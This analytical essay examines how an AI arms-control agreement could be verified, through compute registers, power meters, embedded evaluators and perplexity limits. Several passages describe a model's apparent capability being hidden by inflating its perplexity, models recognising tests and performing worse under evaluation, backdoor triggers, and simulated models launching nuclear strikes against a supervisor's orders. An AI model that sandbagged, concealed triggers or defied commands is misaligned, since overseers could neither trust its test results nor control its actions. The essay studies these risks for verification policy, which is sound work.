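A data centre could use compute accounting to show that it has not carried out an undeclared run. It would keep a register of its chips' work, let monitors test the register, and show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

A centre with 20,000 chips has about 175 million chip-hours a year. A secret run at the threshold would use 28 million of them, so about 16% of the register would have to be false. Monitors could re-run the work in randomly chosen entries and compare the results. If the entries are of equal size, 20 re-runs have a 97% chance of including at least one false entry. Sampling works much better here than it would have for Soviet seismic events, because a large training run can't be hidden in a few entries.

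That figure assumes a re-run exposes every false entry. As with visits to declared sites, extra re-runs can make up for a test that often misses false entries, but not for one that a false entry would pass every time. Baker and colleagues list tests for doctored code and data among the unsolved research problems. Honest entries could also fail, because the same program can give slightly different results when it runs twice.

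Re-running a computation means handing over its code and data, so both governments would need a computing cluster that they trusted not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order".

Power meters can help monitors check whether the register is complete. If a centre's electricity use suggests that its chips were busy for 95% of a month and the register accounts for only 80%, monitors know to ask about the rest. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify the type of work if a government wanted to disguise it. Temporary access to the code might help, because monitors could then learn what readings each type of work produces.

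A tap on the links between chips would provide much more detail, since chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. However, it would be difficult to prove from that traffic that the cluster ran only the declared work. A secure processor beside each chip could also save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declaration. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

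Baker and colleagues expect that features inside the chip itself could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Some commercial chips already offer Confidential Computing, which runs a program in a sealed area that outsiders can't read. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models* (2026) describes a start-up, Lucid Computing, that is building software to run in such an area. The software would check whether a particular model was running, or whether the chip was being used for training, and release only a yes or a no, as the information barrier for warheads does.

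A government would have to trust the chip's maker. Free Times notes that China is sceptical of Western verification technology and points to a 2025 dispute with Nvidia, after American lawmakers had suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Washington held in mid-2026 that the tools were too immature to support a treaty.

Negotiators could also make it easier for monitors to tell whether a data centre is used only for inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections in data centres declared as inference-only. For example, groups of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors would check the cabling without seeing any code, much as missile counting rules spared inspectors from looking at the warheads.

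Monitors at declared data centres could have more data than they can use, but they lack a dependable way to tell a true register from a false one. Extra money would probably do more good if spent on trials in which one team tries to fool the verification methods than on collecting more logs. Baker and colleagues recommend such trials, along with pilot programmes.

### People who know

Whistleblowers and interviews can reveal any kind of violation, including ones that no device would record, and neither needs new technology. Interviewers can check several employees' answers for inconsistencies. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them. They call the effectiveness of both methods unclear, because it depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

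Biopreparat's defectors show how much one insider can reveal, but a government can keep insiders silent for a long time. Apparently none of the 27,000 people in Iraq's nuclear programme alerted the inspectors before the 1991 war. As with Katz's hidden missiles, the large number did little to improve the chance of detection, because whatever silenced one person probably silenced the rest. A secret AI training run would probably involve far fewer people who could report it.

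Collection is also the bottleneck for reports from employees, but a bigger budget may not help. They need a safe way to report and some protection afterwards, and a government that is cheating has strong reasons to withhold both.

National intelligence agencies don't need the other side's permission to collect information, so they could start before any agreement existed. Other countries would struggle to check the agencies' reports, as with the additional data that Washington says it has about Lop Nor.

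### Data centres that nobody has declared

Monitors can't use meters, taps or re-runs to check a data centre they don't know exists. Free Times likewise criticises the start-ups' tools because they can't detect covert training in hidden data centres and depend on the inspected side's goodwill.

Satellites could help a little. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, 20,000 chips need 30 megawatts. That takes a substation and a lot of cooling equipment, which a satellite can photograph. But many factories use as much power, and so do data centres that do no AI work, so heavy power use is weak evidence of AI work, as it was weak evidence in the case of the guarded building.

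Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, though they would do some of both. Developers are getting better at distributed training, in which separate data centres work on one model. Monitors may therefore have to include fairly small sites, which are more numerous and harder to spot. An inventory of chips works better here than a list of buildings, because it can show that a chip is missing wherever the chip is.

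Baker and colleagues describe their layers as largely independent, which matters for undeclared sites. If three technical layers each catch 90% of violations at known chips and fail independently, together they miss only one violation in 1,000. But if all three rely on the same inventory to decide which chips to monitor, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the chips in a secret run aren't on it, together they would miss at least one secret run in ten. Adding a fourth device to the known chips would hardly change that. A whistleblower or a foreign agent might still reveal the run, since neither needs the inventory.

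Collection, more than analysis, limits what monitors can learn about undeclared sites. The most useful additions would be better chip records and more human sources. Monitors would also need the right to follow up tips at undeclared sites, as nuclear inspectors can under the Additional Protocol.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, two American companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them. The evaluators assess the safety of the companies' models, not their use of compute, but the terms of their access show what a developer will let an outsider see.

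Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. OpenAI signed up four evaluators in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that each gets the access its task requires, which may include source code, training data, unfinished models and conversations with researchers.

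| Evaluator | What it examines or can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | METR, subject to narrow redactions by Anthropic |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, some unreleased, with training data and records of flagged behaviour | The evaluator, subject to redactions and requests for delay by OpenAI |
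| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | As above |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of model alignment | As above |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | As above, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI's evaluators also work to short deadlines. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with a team of six, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but complains that the terms fall short of a September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

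Anthropic says it can't publish everything because some information, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. The reference agreement would require a country to declare those same facts. Anthropic's solution is to let a trusted outsider see sensitive material and publish conclusions, which is roughly the job of the joint secretariat.

A company's right to redact matters less if the evaluator can discuss the redactions. METR can publicly question Anthropic's redactions without revealing the redacted material, and OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work. Readers then at least know that something is missing and whether the evaluator thinks it should be. Under a treaty, a secretariat with the same right to discuss redactions could report that a country had withheld its power readings for March, and the other party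 could draw its own conclusions.

We can learn much less from these arrangements about a rival government. The evaluators work at known companies that invited them, and nobody has asked them to look for laboratories elsewhere. The companies also choose the evaluators, which concerns experts, CNA reports. They will still do so under the White House's AI accord, in which American companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Neither Washington nor Beijing would accept inspectors whom the other had picked and paid, so the treaty would have to specify who appoints the secretariat's staff and what the host may redact.

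## What analysis would have to settle in an agreement on AI

If monitoring under an agreement on AI worked as planned, every large data centre would be listed, the meters would be accurate and the registers would match what the chips did. The monitors would then know how much computing each country had done, but not how capable the resulting models were or how they would behave. They couldn't learn this from more logs of the same kind.

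### Why counting operations isn't enough

In his War on the Rocks article, Mark Daley, a Canadian AI professor, sets the imaginary agreement's threshold in arithmetic operations because a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and monitors can observe these before anyone uses the model. He treats compute as a warning sign, not a measure of capability. As developers find better algorithms, they get the same capability from fewer operations.

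Anthropic's recent models show how loose the link between training compute and capability has become. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. An agreement with a threshold of 10^26 operations would not have required anyone to declare those models. METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its conclusion that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Monitors who tracked only compute would have missed this faster improvement.

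Caputo (2025) anticipated part of this in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Many laws assumed that developers would get better models by scaling up pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But companies were already turning to models that reason at length before answering, which use more compute after training.

Negotiators could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but smaller runs are easier to hide. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run of about 1.1 × 10^25 operations achieves what 10^26 did. A cheat could finish it in 58 days with about 2,200 chips instead of 20,000. In a data centre with 20,000 chips, hiding it would mean falsifying less than 2% of the year's register. Twenty random re-runs would have a 30% chance of including a false entry, compared with 97%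 for the larger run, and monitors would need nearly 200 re-runs to get back to 97%.

The monitors' workload depends on an estimate of algorithmic progress, which meters do not provide. Baker and colleagues add that even proof that a model took fewer than a set number of operations does not show that the limit addresses the danger. Whether it does requires separate analysis.

### Measuring how well a model predicts

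Perplexity is a measure closer to capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by their perplexity, and published OpenAI's own figures (Pachocki 2026).

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

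loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p  
perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.70 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower loss means better prediction.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. But Reuters observed that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI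 Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, which is that it falls when algorithms improve, even if the number of operations stays the same. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who, writing in a personal capacity, prefers it to compute alone for that reason.

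Comparing companies' losses per token takes some care, though, because Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,170. If one divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second would already be in the range of about 0.68 to 0.70 where Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities. Dividing by words instead of tokens removes the difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment isn't hard.

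A harder problem is that perplexity does not measure the capability a model gains after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good answers, which can make it far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Pachocki acknowledges this, according to Mint's *Explained*. Kaplan's reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), describes loss as an excellent research tool with serious drawbacks as a limit. IT之家 gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, which compare loss with a score that Anthropic compiles from many capability tests.

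| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher. Kaplan also warns that limiting pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores. Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, but the figures in the table support the objection.

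### How to look less capable

Kaplan also objects that developers can easily game the measure. AI companies normally want their models to score well, but a limit would give them a reason to make their models score badly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the crude example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model might still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur.

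Auditors would notice that. The company could be slightly subtler by multiplying every probability by 0.9 and giving the remaining 10% to a nonsense symbol that never appears in real text. The loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A model with a true loss of 0.80 would score 0.905 and look no better than GPT-4o, but the company could restore its full ability by deleting the symbol.

Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Even then, it might be unclear what counts as gaming if a company changes its tokens or trains for something other than predicting the next token. They also worry that companies would keep inventing better algorithms while the limit held, which would let a thief or a company that broke the limit catch up very quickly. They still favour the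 proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could improve a weak standard over time.

Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and resident auditors. That seems right, since compute does not capture improvements in algorithms, and perplexity does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. But the measures will sometimes disagree, as they do for GPT-4.5 and o3, so the parties would have to settle beforehand which one takes precedence.

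### What a normal month looks like

Suppose a data centre's register lists only work for customers, but its power use stays flat, day and night, for five weeks. Customer demand usually falls at night, so a steady load suggests a training run. But the operator might instead be filling the quiet hours with other permitted jobs, which would also keep power use flat.

If a secret run would produce a flat reading 60% of the time, how strongly such a reading suggests a violation depends on how often honest data centres produce one. If they do so in 2% of months, the likelihood ratio is 30, and the chance of a violation rises from 5% to 61%. If they do so in 40% of months, the ratio is 1.5 and the chance rises only to 7%. Monitors can't find out which figure is right by using better meters. Baker and colleagues list a related task among their open problems, which is to work out how hard the chips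 should be working and what power readings to expect, given a job and the details of a cluster.

Collecting a baseline takes time. If a pattern never appears in n independent records, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. Showing that flat readings occur in fewer than 2% of months without cheating would therefore take about 150 monthly records with no flat readings (about a year's data from 13 centres). The best time to collect them is before an agreement takes effect, while companies have little reason to disguise their work. Afterwards, a cheat's readings would become part of the baseline, which would also need regular updating because companies change how they use their chips.

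Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In one illustration, a company spends 64% of its compute on research into more capable models and 19% on serving customers, and leaves 7% idle. Their aim is to slow AI development, but monitors would also learn from several years of disclosures what is ordinary. Sorting compute into these categories takes judgement, however. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic itself decides where safety work ends and capabilities work begins when it applies its new rule against using a fresh model for capabilities research for 14 days.

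The same post questions Anthropic's announcement that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Nobody outside the company saw the original date, so outsiders can't measure the delay. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in its share prospectus would carry legal risk. If a country promised a similar pause in a treaty, other governments would first need its training schedule on record.

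Even a well-informed evaluator can have trouble choosing a baseline. METR compared Anthropic's current progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In that case, some of the apparent doubling would be a return to normal.

### What a military model will do

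An agreement might limit what a model does instead of how a country trains it. For example, two governments might promise that no AI system will disobey a commander by launching a weapon. Inspectors could receive the system's code and weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and still not know whether it would obey.

*Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, a June 2026 press report from Help Net Security, contrasts checking AI models with the INF Treaty's neutron checks on missiles. A model's weights give no comparable outward sign of whether it will escalate a conflict. The report names no source paper, but it may well be a summary of *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, which has the same missile example and much of the same argument. This resemblance is the only evidence of a connection.

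Researchers can't yet predict a model's behaviour by examining its weights, so inspectors have to run the model and watch what it does. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which five models, including GPT-4, played national leaders in simulated crises, and all five tended to escalate. In a later experiment with twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Those models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how today's would behave. But they do show that a test can expose bad behaviour when a model doesn't try to hide it.

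A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence. If a model behaves well in 3,000 simulated crises, inspectors can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 crises of the same kind. A system that made 100 decisions a day at that failure rate would fail about every ten days. A country could also train its model to misbehave only when it receives a secret code, which random tests would almost certainly not include. Help Net Security compares this to malicious software that stays inactive until it reaches a real target.

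A model may also recognise a test without any secret code. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models. The researchers compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in real use of the company's coding tool. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, but in only 5% to 24% of real ones. They did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test than in real use. They succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed the test's purpose correctly, but only 23% when they thought it was checking whether they would resist malicious instructions, which calls for roughly the opposite behaviour.

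The test cases only roughly matched real ones, and six models is a small sample. Still, an inspector could not correct test results by assuming that models behave better when watched, because these models behaved worse.

Inspectors could more easily check that a country is using the model it showed them. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single weight, could prove that two copies match. But someone would have to fingerprint the copy inside a working weapons system, and few armed forces would let a rival do that. For now, monitors could verify some claims about how a country made a model and, with access, which model it uses, but not a promise about how the model will act in war.

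### Better analysis finds more secrets

Daley argues that better analysis has drawbacks for the inspected country, even though it needs no extra visitors. The software that finds a banned training run in compliance data can also find things the treaty doesn't cover. A series of routine reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in the reports might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers, even a narrow report could help a rival guess when the next model will arrive. A country also has to consider what future software could extract from records a rival has stored.

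Better analysis can make an agreement harder to reach because it worsens the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. When the monitoring country's analysts improve, an inspected country can expose more without granting any further access. It may respond by handing over less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the monitoring country can then use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which makes espionage a greater worry again.

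Daley's remedy is a requirement called filterability. The compliance claim should be technically and institutionally separable from everything else in the data, and the inspected country should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on.

How much a monitoring device reveals depends on the question it answers. If it reported every day whether a cluster was training a model, a year of answers would show a rival the laboratory's whole training schedule. If it instead reported every day whether the cluster had done any undeclared work above the limit, an honest country's answer would always be "no", and a year of answers would reveal nothing about its schedule, however skilled the rival's analysts were. Frequent answers matter because a run can finish in 58 days, and Daley cautions that detection after training has ended provides information but no warning.

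The device still has to see the sensitive data, so both sides must trust it. It would also leak something whenever it stopped reporting. A Lawfare article expresses hope that cryptography could let a country prove the result of an agreed calculation without showing its data. That would protect the secret, but the proof would be of little use if the country entered a false register or left out a data centre. Daley calls it a conjecture that filterability would work against a determined state. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited tasks. No safeguard in a treaty can stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources.

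### METR and the redacted evidence

METR's work at Anthropic is a useful test of filterability. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

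METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but readers can't weigh the missing evidence themselves. Infobae reports that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying that the evidence might show others how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the statement.

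The filter released the verdict without the grounds for it. That might be acceptable for a simple measurement such as a warhead scan, where both sides agree in advance on what each reading means and a bare "match" is enough. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. When experts with the full data are unsure, outsiders learn much less from a verdict alone.

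The two organisations also interpreted a threshold differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Giving METR more access would not necessarily settle this disagreement, because it is partly about what the threshold means.

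Filterability therefore suits what Heuer called data-driven questions, such as whether a country ran an undeclared job above the limit. It works much less well for questions such as whether AI is speeding up AI research dangerously. A treaty that depends on the second type of question would need analysts whom both governments trust to see the evidence.

### Exercises, panels and exchanges

Three kinds of institution might supply such analysts or give them better evidence. One is the joint exercise, which would test monitoring methods on known cases, as the nuclear explosions of 1988 did for seismologists. Daley wants agencies, laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists to find out what each method detects, what sensitive information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning, before governments commit themselves to positions. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which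 spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. AI is changing too fast for such a long process, so Daley suggests short cycles of testing that could begin unofficially or separately in each country.

Such exercises would also help against the worst-case thinking that Panda and McKeon warn about. They accept that governments can't ignore terrible possibilities when a technology has such large consequences, but uncertainty about a rival can push governments into burdensome precautions. Daley recalls that in the debate over muffled nuclear tests, opponents of a ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and then argue that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled it out.

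A measured detection rate would make it harder to assume that a cheat would always succeed. Suppose a team tries to hide a training run 20 times in an exercise, and monitors catch it 17 times. The true detection rate is probably between 62% and 97%. If a government starts with a 20% suspicion and the monitors find nothing, its suspicion should fall to about 4% if the detection rate is 85%, or 9% if it is 62%. An official who assumes that a cheat would always succeed would stay at 20% no matter how often monitors found nothing. A real government might be more inventive than the test team, so monitors should repeat the exercise with new teams and new tricks.

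A standing technical panel could run these exercises and interpret odd readings. Daley proposes that its members have security clearance or the trust of both sides, and that it keep its methods secret so that cheats can't learn to evade them, but publish its conclusions with ranges of uncertainty. The panel should also keep its estimates separate from any allowance for caution, which the American panel on Soviet test yields failed to do. Daley concedes that the panel can't create assurance unless both governments trust it with secrets.

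Panda and McKeon want advisers to meet and technical work to start now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. They also propose an exchange between verification experts. The exchange would be the cheapest of these measures and the easiest to arrange between rivals. But joint exercises deserve most of the money, because only they would produce the error rates that monitors now have to guess.

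### Doubts about the nuclear comparison

Some critics think arms control is the wrong model for AI. The National Institute for Public Policy calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. In its view, AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete over the chips, factories, talent and energy behind it. This objection is strong against a treaty that tried to fix a balance of AI power by counting models, but weaker against an agreement to declare large training runs, which caps nothing and depends on inputs that monitors can count.

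Daley borrows the methods of arms control but doubts part of the strategic comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Some nuclear agreements rested on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. If a lead in AI might give one country a lasting monopoly, that country would have little reason to warn others of its progress.

Others think critics exaggerate the technical difficulties and underrate the political ones. An article in the German magazine IPG-Journal argues that being able to count nuclear weapons doesn't make them easy to verify. Even after decades of negotiation, American and Russian inspectors saw only part of each other's arsenals, and other nuclear states don't allow such inspections at all. For AI, the article suggests that countries need only submit the models most likely to be dangerous. But each country would presumably choose which models to submit, so this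 would have the same weakness as safeguards that check only declared sites.

Its main example is Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In 2018 Huawei agreed to technical checks by British security agencies and set up a centre in Brussels where others could examine its source code. Many European countries still rejected its equipment, for what the article calls political reasons. Another possible explanation is that a code review can't show what a later update will do or how the company would respond to an order from its government, so a cautious buyer might have refused even after a clean review.

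Panda and McKeon agree that politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification. Better analysis won't make a government want an agreement, but poor analysis can help officials who don't want one, as the dispute over Soviet test yields showed. The IPG-Journal article argues that governments have not agreed which uses of AI are unacceptable. Until they do, analysts can't choose the right measure. For example, a record of large training runs would help a government that fears being surprised by a rival's progress, but would do little for one that fears drones that fire without permission.
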